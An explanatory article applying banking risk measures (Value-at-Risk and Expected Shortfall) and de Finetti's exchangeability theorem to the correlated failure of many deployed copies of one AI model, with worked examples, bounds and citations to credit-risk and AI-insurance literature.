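# Expected Shortfall when copies of one AI model fail together

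## The question and the two measures of tail loss

Expected Shortfall (ES), a risk measure from banking and insurance, is the average loss over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Banks use it alongside an older measure, Value-at-Risk (VaR), to judge how much capital they need against a very bad year. The same arithmetic applies to a large number of AI systems that may fail on the same day. It matters most when the systems are copies of one AI model, which all share the same learned parameters (weights).

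Suppose 100 firms each run one copy of the same AI model to do the same job, such as checking supplier invoices before payment. Each failure costs the affected firm the same amount. An occasion is one draw of circumstances shared by all the copies, such as a working day or a software release. The failure indicator Xᵢ equals 1 if copy i fails on that occasion and 0 if it does not. Since every failure costs the same, we can measure the total loss by the number of failures, L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X₁₀₀.

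Two numbers usually summarise such a system. The failure probability p is the chance that a single copy fails on an occasion, averaged over occasions. The failure correlation ρ is the correlation between the failure indicators of two copies:

ρ = (P(both copies fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

It is 0 when the two copies fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. Neither number fully describes the failures; only the joint failure law, the probability distribution of all 100 indicators together, does.

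Insurers already face a version of this case. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies reliance on a few foundation models (large trained networks on which many other products run) as the one genuinely new problem for the industry. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who has argued that an insurer may absorb one very large AI loss at one client but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that hits many clients at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists dependence on a handful of such providers among the sources of accumulated loss, though it adds that a provider maintains several model families that fail in different ways. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), private insurers can pool the separate failures of individual systems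 if claims are bounded and verifiable. But a faulty update to a shared AI model reaches all the provider's customers together, so the losses do not average out.

### Two laws with the same expected loss

Let p, the chance that a given copy fails on a given occasion, be 0.3%. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) uses this figure as the one-year default probability of an A-rated borrower, in a portfolio of 100 such borrowers. For 100 copies, the expected loss is 100 × 0.003 = 0.3 copies.

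If the copies fail independently, L follows the binomial distribution. No copy fails on about 74.0% of occasions, one fails on 22.3%, two fail on 3.3%, and three or more fail on only 0.35%, so ten failures at once would be extremely unlikely.

The opposite extreme is an all-or-nothing law, under which no copy fails on 99.7% of occasions and all 100 fail together on the remaining 0.3%. A common shock is an event of positive probability in which every copy fails at once, and under this law copies fail in no other way. The expected loss is still 0.3 copies. Any given copy still has a 0.3% chance of failing, so a firm that watched only its own copy could not tell the two laws apart.

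The difference lies in the tail, which VaR and ES measure in different ways. VaR at level α is the smallest number x such that the loss is at most x with probability at least α. At α = 99% with independent failures, the loss is at most 1 on 96.3% of occasions and at most 2 on 99.6%, so VaR is 2. Under the all-or-nothing law, the loss is zero on 99.7% of occasions, so VaR is 0.

By this measure, the arrangement that can bring down all 100 firms in one day is the safer of the two. The calculation is correct, but VaR is only the threshold where the worst 1% of occasions begins. It doesn't measure how large the losses get beyond that threshold.

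ES at level α is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Under the all-or-nothing law, the worst 1% of occasions consists of the 0.3% on which all 100 copies fail and another 0.7% on which none does. The average is (0.003 × 100 + 0.007 × 0) / 0.01 = 30 copies. With independent failures, the same calculation gives 2.38. The two laws have the same expected loss, but ES is more than twelve times as high when the copies fail together, which is the ordering one would want.

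Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a more general version of this result. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, and their subject is a fleet of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as producing predictions) built on one foundation model. They write each agent's harm as a shared part plus a part of its own. The shared part has an average size M per agent and occurs with probability q, for all agents at once; the agents' own parts are independent of one another, with mean μ. Provided that q is no greater than 1 − α, the ES of the average harm per agent tends to

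M × q / (1 − α) + μ

as the fleet grows. Setting M = 1, μ = 0 and q = 0.3% gives 0.3 per copy, or 30 per hundred, as above. If there is no common shock, ES tends to μ alone, which is just the expected loss.

In a larger fleet of 10,000 copies, each with an independent 0.3% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is 30 and the 99% ES is about 46, less than half a percent of the fleet. Under the all-or-nothing law, the ES is 3,000, the same 30% of the fleet as before. Adding copies therefore reduces the ES as a share of the fleet when failures are independent, but not when a common shock makes every copy fail. However, the theorem takes the existence of the shock and its probability as given. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameter values illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem.

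### Which definition of Expected Shortfall

Many texts define ES by a shorter formula, E[L | L ≥ VaR], the average loss given that the loss is at least as large as VaR. This equals the average over the worst 1% when the loss varies continuously, but the two can differ greatly when the loss is a whole number, such as a count of failed copies.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain the problem by asking how one would estimate the average from a sample. If all copies fail on 30 of 10,000 occasions under the all-or-nothing law, the average over the worst 1% is the average of the 100 largest losses. Thirty of these are 100 and seventy are zero, so the average is 30. The shorter formula instead averages over every occasion on which the loss was at least VaR. Because VaR is 0 and every loss is at least 0, it averages over all 10,000 occasions and returns 0.3, which is just the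 expected loss.

The remedy is a correction term. In the form that Frey and McNeil (2002), in *VaR and Expected Shortfall in Portfolios of Dependent Credit Risks*, give for losses, with v standing for VaR at level α,

ES = ( E[L; L ≥ v] + v × (1 − α − P(L ≥ v)) ) / (1 − α)

where E[L; L ≥ v] means the expected value of L counted only on the outcomes with L ≥ v. The second term removes the surplus when outcomes at or above v take up more than the worst 1%. For independent failures v is 2, and losses of two or more have a probability of 3.67%, so the term takes out 2.67 percentage points' worth of occasions with exactly two failures. For the all-or-nothing law v is 0 and the term vanishes; what rescues the estimate is the division by 0.01, where the shorter formula divides by P(L ≥ 0) = 1.

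| 100 copies, p = 0.3%, α = 99% | Independent failures | All-or-nothing law |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Failure correlation ρ | 0 | 1 |
| VaR | 2 | 0 |
| Shorter formula, E[L \| L ≥ VaR] | 2.10 | 0.3 |
| ES, average of the worst 1% | 2.38 | 30 |

The shorter formula therefore ranks the two laws in the wrong order, as VaR does. Fontana and colleagues use this formula, and for p = 0.3% the lowest ES they report is 0.3 at each of three confidence levels. The all-or-nothing law is one of the laws that produce this minimum, even though it is the one under which everything fails at once.

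*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) gives the general form of this pattern. For a single asset that loses an amount N with a probability p smaller than the tail share, VaR is 0, the shorter formula gives N × p, and ES is N × p divided by the tail share. With N = 100, p = 0.3% and a tail of 1%, these are the 0, 0.3 and 30 in the table. Acerbi and Tasche also prove that ES changes continuously with the confidence level for any distribution, whereas VaR can jump. Under the all-or-nothing law, VaR is 0 up to a level of 99.7% and 100 at any higher level, so a committee's choice between 99.5% and 99.9% would determine whether VaR showed any risk. ES rises from 6 at the 95% level to 30 at 99% and 60 at 99.5%, and reaches 100 at 99.7%.

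### Coherence, and the fifty bonds

Another objection to VaR concerns how it behaves when risks are combined. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 that any sensible measure of risk should satisfy four axioms, and a measure that satisfies them is called coherent. Adding a loss that is sure to occur should raise the measured risk by exactly the amount of that loss. Doubling a position should double its risk. A position that never loses more than another should not have a higher risk. Finally, the risk of two positions held together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. This last property is called subadditivity, and it expresses the idea that diversification does not increase risk.

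VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. Frey and McNeil show the failure with 50 corporate bonds. Each bond costs 95 and pays back 100, or nothing if the issuer defaults. Defaults are independent, and each has a probability of 2%. An investor with 9,500 can buy 100 units of a single bond or two units of each of the fifty. The expected profit is 300 either way.

An investor who puts everything in one bond gains 500 with a probability of 98%. This is more than 95%, so the 95% VaR is −500, which is a gain. If the investor spreads the money evenly over fifty bonds, the 95% level corresponds to three defaults, and VaR is 200 × 3 − 500 = 100. A manager told to minimise VaR would put the whole sum into one bond and accept a one-in-fifty chance of losing all of it. The 95% ES, calculated from the same figures, is 3,500 for the single bond and about 186 for the fifty. Frey and McNeil prove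 that the even spread has the lowest risk under every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses.

A hundred copies under the all-or-nothing law are in effect a hundred units of one bond. Either all of them fail or none do, even though they look like separate positions because they are in different firms. This is why VaR came out lower for them than for the independent copies.

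The shorter formula does not fix the problem with subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche take two bonds that never default together. Suppose each loses 100 with a probability of 0.6%, and consider the worst 1% of outcomes. The shorter formula gives 0.6 for each bond, which sums to 1.2, but 100 for the pair. ES gives 60 for each bond, which sums to 120, and 100 for the pair, so the pair's figure does not exceed the sum, as subadditivity requires.

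Other coherent measures exist, but Tasche (2002), in *Expected shortfall and beyond*, characterises ES as the smallest one that depends only on the loss distribution and never falls below VaR. Any other coherent measure that meets these two conditions therefore gives a figure at least as high as ES.

### When the estimate depends on the assumed law

Even a good measure has to be computed from a joint failure law, which nobody observes directly. Over a record of 100 working days, failures might look independent, at a rate of 0.2% per copy. Independent failures at that rate give a 99% VaR of 2 and an ES of 2.1. If there were also a common shock with a one-in-a-thousand chance per day, VaR would still be 2, but ES would be 11.9. Nine times out of ten, a 100-day record would contain no such shock and would look exactly like a record from a world in which the shock was impossible.

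An estimate is model-sensitive when it changes greatly between joint distributions of failures that fit the same data. In credit risk, Fontana and colleagues call this danger "model risk", and they distinguish choosing the wrong distribution from miscalibrating a given one. Both errors are hard to avoid because joint defaults are rare and records of them are scarce.

Even exact values of p and ρ do not generally determine ES. If the copies are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them leaves the joint failure law unchanged, then 101 probabilities specify that law, one for each possible number of failures from 0 to 100. These probabilities must sum to one and match the given p and ρ, which gives three equations for 101 unknowns. The other 98 degrees of freedom are limited only by the requirement that no probability be negative, and ES depends on them.

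How far can ES move when p and ρ stay fixed and only the form of the law changes? Credit analysts have studied this question for more than two decades for borrowers who share an economy but run separate businesses. Their answers may not carry over to AI, because copies of an AI model share every weight. Nagaraj and Lee hold that the hidden common factor in credit portfolios "maps directly" onto the shared foundation model of a fleet. That may be right, but it is a claim about how copies actually fail, so mathematics alone cannot settle it.

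## What de Finetti's theorem says about copies that fail together

The 98 degrees of freedom that p and ρ leave open are easier to picture if we write the joint failure law in a form that Bruno de Finetti presented at a congress in Bologna in 1928. If the failure indicators are part of an infinite exchangeable sequence, the distribution of a single number between 0 and 1 determines their joint law.

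### Exchangeability in a fleet of three

Three copies have eight possible joint outcomes on any occasion, from no failures to three. If the copies are exchangeable, swapping their labels doesn't change the probabilities, so outcomes with the same number of failures are equally likely. In one such case, no copy fails on 90% of occasions, each copy fails alone on 2%, each pair fails without the third on 1%, and all three fail on the remaining 1%. Each copy then fails on 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5% of occasions.

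Now suppose that A and B run on the same server. They fail together without C on 3% of occasions, and no other pair fails without the third copy. A and B each fail alone on 1% of occasions, C fails alone on 4%, and all three fail on 1% as before. Each copy still has a 5% failure probability, and the number of failures has the same distribution as in the first case. But the law is no longer exchangeable, because A and B both fail on 4% of occasions while A and C both fail on only 1%. An insurer of all three firms would therefore face the same distribution of total loss in both cases, but an insurer of only A and B would not.

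De Finetti's condition for repeated trials is that all sequences of n trials with h successes must be equally probable, whatever order the successes come in. *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"* (Alvarez-Melis and Broderick, 2015) gives his examples in English, including throws of a coin that may or may not be fair. A marksman's shots do not meet the condition, because he improves with practice and then tires, and neither do rainy days, because they come in spells. For AI copies, the trials are labeled by firm or server instead of by position in time, but the condition is the same. Whether real copies meet it is an empirical question for later.

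### The theorem and why it holds

Let S be the number of failures among N copies (the loss L of the previous section, when N is 100). If the copies belong to an endless exchangeable sequence, there is exactly one probability distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every N and k,

P(S = k) = C(N,k) ∫ q^k (1−q)^(N−k) dF(q)

Here C(N,k) is the number of ways to pick k copies out of N. The product q^k (1−q)^(N−k) is the probability that those k fail and the others do not, if each fails independently with probability q. The integral averages this probability over all values of q, weighted by the mixing distribution F. One could simulate any such law by drawing a single failure rate Q from F for the whole occasion and then letting each copy fail independently with probability Q.

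Both laws of the previous section have this form. For independent failures, F puts all its weight on 0.3%. For the all-or-nothing law, it puts 99.7% on zero and 0.3% on one. The all-or-nothing case also shows that the formula covers copies that always behave identically. Given Q, each copy's outcome is certain, and events that are certain are trivially independent.

We will use a law between these extremes below, in which Q is 10% on 2% of occasions, which we call bad days, and about 0.102% on all the others. The failure probability p is again 0.3%.

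We can see why the theorem holds by comparing the copies to balls in an urn. Suppose our ten copies are the first ten in a line of 10,000, of which M fail. By exchangeability, every set of M copies is equally likely to be the set that fails. Our ten are therefore like ten balls drawn without replacement from an urn of 10,000, of which M are black. The joint distribution of the ten copies is exactly the average of the distributions for such draws over the possible values of M, weighted by their probabilities. De Finetti's calculation starts from this relation.

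If we put each ball back after drawing it, the ten draws become independent, each with a chance M/10,000 of being black. Replacement makes a difference only if some ball comes up twice. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) gives the short argument that with m draws from N balls, the chance of a repeat is at most m(m−1)/(2N), which is 0.45% here. In a line of a million copies it would be 0.0045%, and it goes to zero as the line grows. The distribution of the failing fraction M/N also approaches a limit, which is F. This is harder to prove, and de Finetti did so with characteristic functions, a standard transform of probability distributions.

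### Correlation and the large fleet

Given Q, two copies both fail with probability Q², so over all occasions they both fail with probability E[Q²]. The covariance of their failure indicators is E[Q²] − p². Since p is the mean of Q, this is simply the variance of Q. Dividing by p(1−p), the variance of one indicator, gives

ρ = Var(Q) / (p(1−p))

The failure correlation therefore measures how much the shared failure rate varies from one occasion to the next. A variance cannot be negative, so neither can ρ, as Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, point out. They split the fluctuation of any such average into a sampling part, which comes from chance within an occasion, and a mixture part, which comes from Q. For the failing fraction S/N the split is

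Var(S/N) = p(1−p) × ( ρ + (1−ρ)/N )

Only the sampling part shrinks as N grows. Under the bad-day law, ρ is just 0.064, but the mixture part accounts for 87% of the variance in a fleet of 100 copies.

In a very large fleet only the shared term remains. Gottschling and Caprio (2026), in *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables*, prove that the average of an exchangeable sequence converges to a random limit, here Q, and not in general to the common mean p. They also bound the error at finite N:

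P( |S/N − Q| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²)

With 10,000 copies, the failing fraction is more than two percentage points away from Q on at most 0.07% of occasions. It can still stay far from p. For example, if all the copies fail on half of occasions and none fail on the rest, p is one half but the failing fraction is always 0 or 1.

The same limit applies to tail risk. Frey and McNeil show that as a homogeneous portfolio grows, its VaR and ES per borrower tend to the VaR and ES of Q, if the quantiles of Q do not jump at the chosen confidence level. They say Gordy's similar result strongly influenced the capital charges for banks in the Basel II proposals. The table compares 99% ES under independent failures and under the bad-day law.

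| Number of copies | ES as share of fleet, independent failures | ES as share of fleet, bad-day law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.38% | 12.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.46% | 10.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.31% | 10.02% |
| Limit | 0.3% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, adding copies lowers the ES share slightly by averaging out the sampling noise around Q, but it can never bring the share below the ES of Q itself. This is because S/N equals Q plus noise that has mean zero whatever value Q takes, and adding such noise cannot reduce ES. Under the bad-day law, an insurer that goes from 10,000 copies to 20,000 raises its ES from about 1,024 failures to about 2,034. The larger pool brings almost none of the usual benefit, although p is the same in both columns and ρ rises only from 0 to 0.064.

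### What a failure record can reveal about Q

De Finetti also found that the m-th moment of the mixing distribution, E[Q^m], is the probability that m given copies all fail. The first moment is p. The second is the probability that two given copies fail together, and it determines ρ when p is known. The third is the probability that three given copies fail together, which p and ρ do not determine.

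Suppose, for example, that Q is 6.7% on about 4.5% of occasions and zero on the rest. Up to rounding, p is 0.3% and ρ is 0.064, the same as under the bad-day law. But the bad days are more frequent and milder, and in a large fleet the 99% ES is 6.7% of the copies instead of 10%.

Whether a longer record could tell the two apart depends on how many copies it covers. For N copies, the expression q^k (1−q)^(N−k) is a polynomial of degree N in q, so its average depends only on the first N moments of F. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) concludes that any other mixing distribution with the same first N moments produces the same distribution of counts. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) works through the case N = 2. A record of two trials at a time yields only two free frequencies, but a mixture of two failure rates has three unknowns (the two rates and the weight between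 them), so no amount of such data can determine all three.

An auditor who observed only two copies could therefore never distinguish the bad-day law from its twin, however long the record. Observing a third copy would, in principle, allow the auditor to tell them apart. All three copies would fail together about once in 50,000 occasions under the bad-day law and about once in 74,000 under the twin. If each occasion is a day, 50,000 occasions take about 137 years.

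Data from a whole fleet remove this obstacle, because with 10,000 copies the fraction that fail on a given day is very close to that day's value of Q. But a hundred days of records still contain only a hundred draws from F, however many copies they cover. Comparing copies on the same day does not make up for the small number of days. Lin and colleagues prove that the mixture part cancels exactly from the difference between the average of a subsample and the average of the whole. A firm that finds its copies failing no more often than everyone else's therefore cannot learn from that difference how bad a shared bad day can be.

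### Fleets of finite size

The theorem needs an infinite sequence, but every real fleet is finite. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) repeats a counterexample from the statistician Persi Diaconis, in which exactly one of two copies fails on every occasion and each is equally likely to be the one. This is exchangeable, but no mixing distribution for the failure probability Q can produce it. The two copies never both fail and never both succeed, so E[Q²] and E[(1−Q)²] would both have to be zero, which would require Q to equal 0 and 1 at the same time.

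Something like this could happen when copies compete. Imagine 100 copies that share a quota of 99 requests, so that on each occasion exactly one of them, at random, gets no answer and fails. The failure probability is 1%, the loss is always 1, and so ES is 1 as well. If the failures were independent with the same p, the 99% ES would be 4.4. The failure correlation under the quota is −1/99, and no exchangeable law for 100 copies can go lower. The reason is that the variance of the count,

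Var(S) = N p(1−p) × ( 1 + (N−1)ρ )

cannot be negative, which requires ρ ≥ −1/(N−1). For 10,000 copies the floor is about −0.0001. Competition of this kind can matter in a small group, but in a large fleet there is hardly any room for negative correlation between every pair.

The urn picture stays exact for finite fleets, so the only error comes from treating draws without replacement as independent. Diaconis and David Freedman bounded this error in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If k variables belong to a set of N exchangeable ones, each with c possible values, then the distance between their joint law and the nearest mixture of independent laws is at most 2ck/N. Distance here means twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two laws assign to any event. A failure indicator has two possible values, so for k = 10 and N = 10,000 the bound is 4 × 10/10,000 = 0.004. The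 two laws' probabilities for any event involving the ten copies therefore differ by at most 0.002.

Diaconis and Freedman showed that the rate k/N is the best possible, though the constant can be improved. Gavalakis and colleagues review a later bound that uses relative entropy, another measure of the distance between distributions. It lowers the largest possible gap for the same ten copies to about 0.0005.

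That approximation can be too loose for a tail measure, because an event in the worst 1% has a probability of at most 0.01 and the 99% ES divides by that 0.01. A gap of ε in probabilities can therefore move the 99% ES of k copies by as much as kε/0.01. For ten copies out of 10,000, this is about half a copy, which is tolerable. For 100 copies out of 10,000, the later bound allows a gap of 0.005 and so an error of up to 50 copies, which makes it nearly worthless as a guarantee for ES.

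If F is the true distribution of the failing fraction M/N, the mixture formula can overstate the ES of a finite fleet but can't understate it. This follows from Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 proof that a total from draws with replacement is at least as spread out as one from draws without replacement, in a sense that makes its ES at least as high.

### Uncertainty or a shared condition

What is Q? The mathematics leaves this open, and people have answered it in two ways.

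For de Finetti, probability was a degree of belief, and Q did not have to exist as a physical thing. Judging the order of the trials to be irrelevant is enough to commit an observer to the mixture formula, where F expresses the observer's uncertainty about the long-run frequency. Gavalakis and colleagues note that statisticians have long seen the theorem as a powerful justification of this subjective view. De Finetti concluded from it that without some F to start from, an observer cannot infer that the probability is close to the observed frequency, however many trials they have seen.

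Credit analysts usually mean something more tangible by Q. In the models that Frey and McNeil describe, Q depends on macroeconomic factors, such as the state of the economy, that all borrowers share and that actually vary from year to year. For AI copies, the counterpart would be a faulty release or an unusual kind of input that reaches all of them on the same day. Defining F as a distribution across occasions fits this physical reading.

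Both readings give the same formula and the same ES for a single occasion, but over a longer period their ES figures can be very different. If bad days are real events that occur independently on 2% of days, a large fleet under the bad-day law usually has about five of them in a year of 250 working days, and the worst 1% of years average just under twelve. The 99% ES for the year is then about 1.4 failures per copy.

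Now suppose instead that the failure rate never changes but nobody knows it, and an analyst assigns a 2% probability that it is 10% and a 98% probability that it is 0.102%. The ES for tomorrow is the same as before. But if the rate is 10%, every day of the year is a bad day, so the 99% ES for the year is 25 failures per copy, assuming nobody intervenes.

Somebody would probably step in, since one day's record from a large fleet would show which of the two rates was true. A trial run before deployment would show it too, and could prevent most of the loss. But the same trial would usually miss bad days that arrive at random, because 98% of days are ordinary. Reducing that risk means finding and removing whatever makes the copies fail together, or running part of the work on something that does not share that cause.

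## How far Expected Shortfall can move: bounds and a worked example

Fontana and colleagues show how to find the highest and lowest possible VaR without trying every joint failure law that matches a given p and ρ, which would be impossible. All exchangeable laws with a given p are weighted averages of a short list of very simple ones, and both extremes occur on that list.

### Building every law from simple ones

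The distribution of the number of failures, S, determines an exchangeable law, so fixing p only constrains the mean of S. For 100 borrowers with p = 1.7%, the value Fontana and colleagues use for a BBB rating, S can have any distribution on the whole numbers from 0 to 100 whose mean is 1.7.

Suppose such a distribution gives some probability to three counts, say 0, 2 and 50. One can shift a little probability from the middle count to the outer two without changing the mean, or shift it the other way. The distribution therefore lies halfway between two others. Only distributions on one or two counts cannot be split like this, and they are the building blocks, or extreme laws. For counts j and k on either side of the mean Np, the weights follow at once:

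P(S = j) = (k − Np)/(k − j) and P(S = k) = (Np − j)/(k − j)

In the example, j is 0 or 1 and k is any whole number from 2 to 100, which gives 2 × 99 = 198 extreme laws. One of them has one failure on 30% of occasions and two on the rest. Another is the all-or-nothing law. Every exchangeable law with this p, including the law for independent failures, is a weighted average of these 198.

The list is short only because we assume exchangeability. For six borrowers with p = 40%, there are 12 extreme laws under this assumption, but Fontana and Semeraro (2022), in *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions*, counted 1,251,069 without it. If all copies have the same p and cause the same loss, the assumption doesn't rule out any distribution of the total loss, because shuffling the labels at random turns any joint law into an exchangeable one without changing the distribution of S or the average correlation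 between pairs.

Fixing ρ as well adds a condition on the mean of S², so an extreme law can put probability on up to three counts. This gives many more extreme laws (32,372 for p = 26.6% and ρ = 1/6), but a computer can still check them all.

Searching the list is enough to bound VaR. If no law on the list has a 99% VaR above 55, then S is at most 55 with probability at least 99% under each law, and therefore under any average of them. A similar argument gives the lower bound.

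The table gives the ranges that Fontana and colleagues found for 100 borrowers, along with the VaR of the beta mixture, a popular credit risk model whose mixing distribution is a beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, can match any p and ρ between 0 and 1, since p = a/(a+b) and ρ = 1/(a+b+1).

| 99% VaR, 100 borrowers | ρ unknown | ρ = 1/6 | ρ = 1/2 | ρ = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3% | 0 to 29 | 1 to 22 (beta 9) | 0 to 21 (beta 4) | 0 to 7 (beta 0) |
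| p = 1.7% | 1 to 100 | 2 to 55 (beta 29) | 1 to 93 (beta 57) | 61 to 100 (beta 94) |
| p = 26.6% | 26 to 100 | 38 to 100 (beta 76) | 63 to 100 (beta 100) | 88 to 100 (beta 100) |

On its own, p = 1.7% barely constrains VaR. VaR must be above 0, because otherwise all 1.7 expected failures would have to come from the worst 1% of occasions, which can contribute at most 1. It can be as high as 100, because under the all-or-nothing law everything fails on 1.7% of occasions, which is more than 1%. Also knowing that the correlation is 1/6 narrows the range to between 2 and 55, and the beta mixture's value of 29 is near the middle.

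The beta mixture, however, tends towards the bottom of the range when p is low and towards the top when p is high. Fontana and colleagues conclude that one cannot call it either a cautious or an optimistic choice, even after fitting it to the right correlation.

In the first row, the beta mixture's VaR falls from 9 to 0 as the correlation rises, because the failures become concentrated in large events that happen on less than 1% of occasions.

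### Expected Shortfall on the same list

In a revised 2020 manuscript, Fontana and colleagues replaced the shorter ES formula with the definition that includes the correction term. At the 99% level, the ES range for p = 0.3% is now 1 to 30, compared with 0.3 to 29 under the shorter formula. For p = 1.7% it is 2 to 100, and for p = 26.6% it is 27 to 100.

They obtained these figures from the extreme laws alone. For the whole class of exchangeable laws they prove only that ES lies between the smallest possible VaR and the loss of the entire portfolio, and they call these bounds "weak and trivial". But the narrower ranges also hold for the whole class when only p is known.

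The upper end needs one line of argument. ES multiplied by 1 − α is the part of the expected loss that falls in the worst 1 − α share of occasions. That part cannot exceed the whole expected loss, so as a share of the fleet

ES ≤ min(1, p/(1−α))

The all-or-nothing law reaches this limit, which for p = 1.7% is the whole fleet.

To find the lower bound, Fontana and Semeraro compare distributions by the convex order. One distribution is below another in this order if it gives a lower or equal average for every convex function. The two then have equal means, and the lower one's ES is no higher at any confidence level. They prove that the lowest distribution of S puts all its probability on the whole numbers next to Np. For p = 0.3% these are 0 and 1, so the smallest ES is 1. In a large fleet the rounding is negligible, and the smallest ES as a share of the fleet is p.

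When ρ is known too, Fadda, Luciano and Semeraro (2024), in *Machine Learning techniques in joint default assessment*, report no comparable formula for a finite portfolio and fall back on enumeration or numerical optimisation. They also state that ES, like VaR, reaches both its bounds at extreme laws. This is true of the lower bound but not quite of the upper one. The reason lies in a well-known formula, which Guan, Jiao and Wang (2022), in *A reverse ES (CVaR) optimization formula*, take as their starting point:

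ES = minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1−α) }

For any fixed t, the expression in braces is an expected value, so mixing two laws averages its values under each. But the best t may differ between the two laws, and the mixture is evaluated at a single t. The ES of the mixture is therefore at least the average of the two laws' ES values, and it can be higher than both.

With p = 1.7% and ρ = 1/6 again, the extreme law on the counts 1, 2 and 55 has a 99% ES of 55, and the one on 1, 2 and 56 has a 99% ES of 54.8. Mixing them in the ratio 61 to 39 gives 55.4, which is higher than any extreme law gives. The error from searching only the list of extreme laws is less than half a copy here, so it hardly matters in practice.

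Fontana and colleagues illustrate a low VaR with an extreme law under which zero copies fail 41.1% of the time, two fail 57.9% of the time, and 55 fail the remaining 0.986% of the time. Its VaR is 2, the lowest possible for this p and ρ, yet its ES is 54.2, close to the highest possible.

All these results assume that every failure costs the same. *Measuring distribution risk in discrete models* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2023) extends the two-point description to losses of any size but leaves the credit application for later work. With unequal losses, the lower bound still holds, but there may be no distribution that reaches it. For instance, if one firm would lose 3 and another 1, the total can always equal 3 only if the first firm always fails and the second never does.

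### The range in a large fleet

As the fleet grows, the ES per copy approaches the ES of the shared failure rate Q, which lies between 0 and 1 and has mean p and variance ρp(1−p). Unlike in the finite case, simple formulas give the highest and lowest ES that Q can have with this mean and variance.

For the upper bound, split the occasions into the worst 1 − α share and the rest. The average of Q over the first group is the ES; call it m. The overall mean is p, so the second group must average p − (m − p)(1−α)/α. The variance of Q is at least as large as the variance between these two group averages, which works out as (m − p)²(1−α)/α. Rearranging gives

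ES ≤ p + √( ρp(1−p) × α/(1−α) )

The two sides are equal when Q takes a single value in each group. This is possible as long as both values lie between 0 and 1. If the upper value would exceed 1, the formula gives too high a result.

The same argument applies to a finite fleet if one uses the variance of S. For 100 borrowers with p = 1.7% and ρ = 1/6, it gives an upper bound of 55.5 on Expected Shortfall, just above the mixture's 55.4.

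According to *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024), Chen and colleagues derived this formula for ES in 2011, and El Ghaoui and colleagues solved the corresponding problem for VaR in 2003. The two answers are the same because VaR can come arbitrarily close to the highest ES.

Averaging the worst possible VaR at each level above α gives a valid upper bound on ES, but the bound is loose because no single distribution has the worst VaR at every level at once. At the 99% level, it is about twice as far above the mean as ES can actually be. Barrieu and Scandolo (2013) warn against this shortcut in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*.

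The lower bound takes a little more work. Give each occasion a weight W between 0 and 1/(1−α), such that the weights average 1. Whatever t is,

W × Q ≤ W × t + max(Q − t, 0)/(1−α)

Averaging both sides over all occasions shows that E[WQ] is at most the expression in the minimum formula. This holds for every t, so ES is at least E[WQ]. Any permitted choice of weights therefore gives a lower bound on ES, and a good choice puts more weight on bad occasions.

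Let W = 1 + k(Q − p), with k as large as the cap on W allows when Q = 1. That value is k = α/((1−α)(1−p)). The weighted average is then p plus k times the variance of Q, so

ES ≥ p + ρp × α/(1−α)

These weights are non-negative only if p ≤ 1 − α. For larger p, the weights W = Q/p give the bound ES ≥ p + ρ(1−p). The two bounds are equal at p = 1 − α.

### A fleet with p = 1% and ρ = 0.10

Consider a very large fleet in which each copy fails on 1% of occasions. If the correlation is unknown, the 99% ES can be anything from 1% of the fleet, when failures are independent, to 100%, when the copies either all fail together or all work.

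If the correlation is 0.10, the variance of Q is 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099, and its standard deviation is 3.15%. At α = 99%, √(α/(1−α)) is 9.95, so the highest possible ES is 1% + 9.95 × 3.15% = 32.3%. The lowest is 1% + 0.1% × 99 = 10.9%. Knowing the correlation narrows the range a great deal, but the highest possible ES is still about three times the lowest.

ES is highest under a distribution with two failure rates, in which 32.3% of the fleet fails on 1% of occasions and 0.68% fails on the rest. The same construction appears in *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand*, as the case where Cantelli's inequality holds with equality. This inequality limits how often a variable exceeds a given value, using only its mean and variance.

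Under this two-rate law, the failing share is at most 0.68% on exactly 99% of occasions, so VaR is 0.68%. For this p and ρ, no law has a lower VaR, even though this one has the highest ES. If the bad occasions make up 1.01% of the total instead of 1.00%, and the two failure rates are adjusted to keep p and ρ the same, VaR rises to 32.1% while ES falls from 32.3% to 32.1%.

The lowest ES can arise from a common shock. Suppose the entire fleet fails with probability s, and otherwise each copy fails independently at a background rate b. Matching p and ρ requires

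b = p(1−ρ) = 0.90% and s = ρp/(1 − p + ρp) = 0.1009%

The worst 1% of occasions then consists of the 0.1009% of all occasions on which the whole fleet fails and another 0.8991% on which 0.90% of the fleet fails. Expected Shortfall is the average over these occasions, 10.9%, which is exactly the lower bound. VaR is 0.90%.

A distribution without any common shock can also reach a 99% ES of 10.9%. Under it, 10.9% of the fleet fails on 9.2% of occasions and nothing fails on the rest. The two fleets have the same p, ρ and 99% ES, but operating them would be very different. If each occasion is a day, the first fleet has a steady trickle of failures and a complete outage about once in 990 days, while the second has a moderately bad day about every eleven days.

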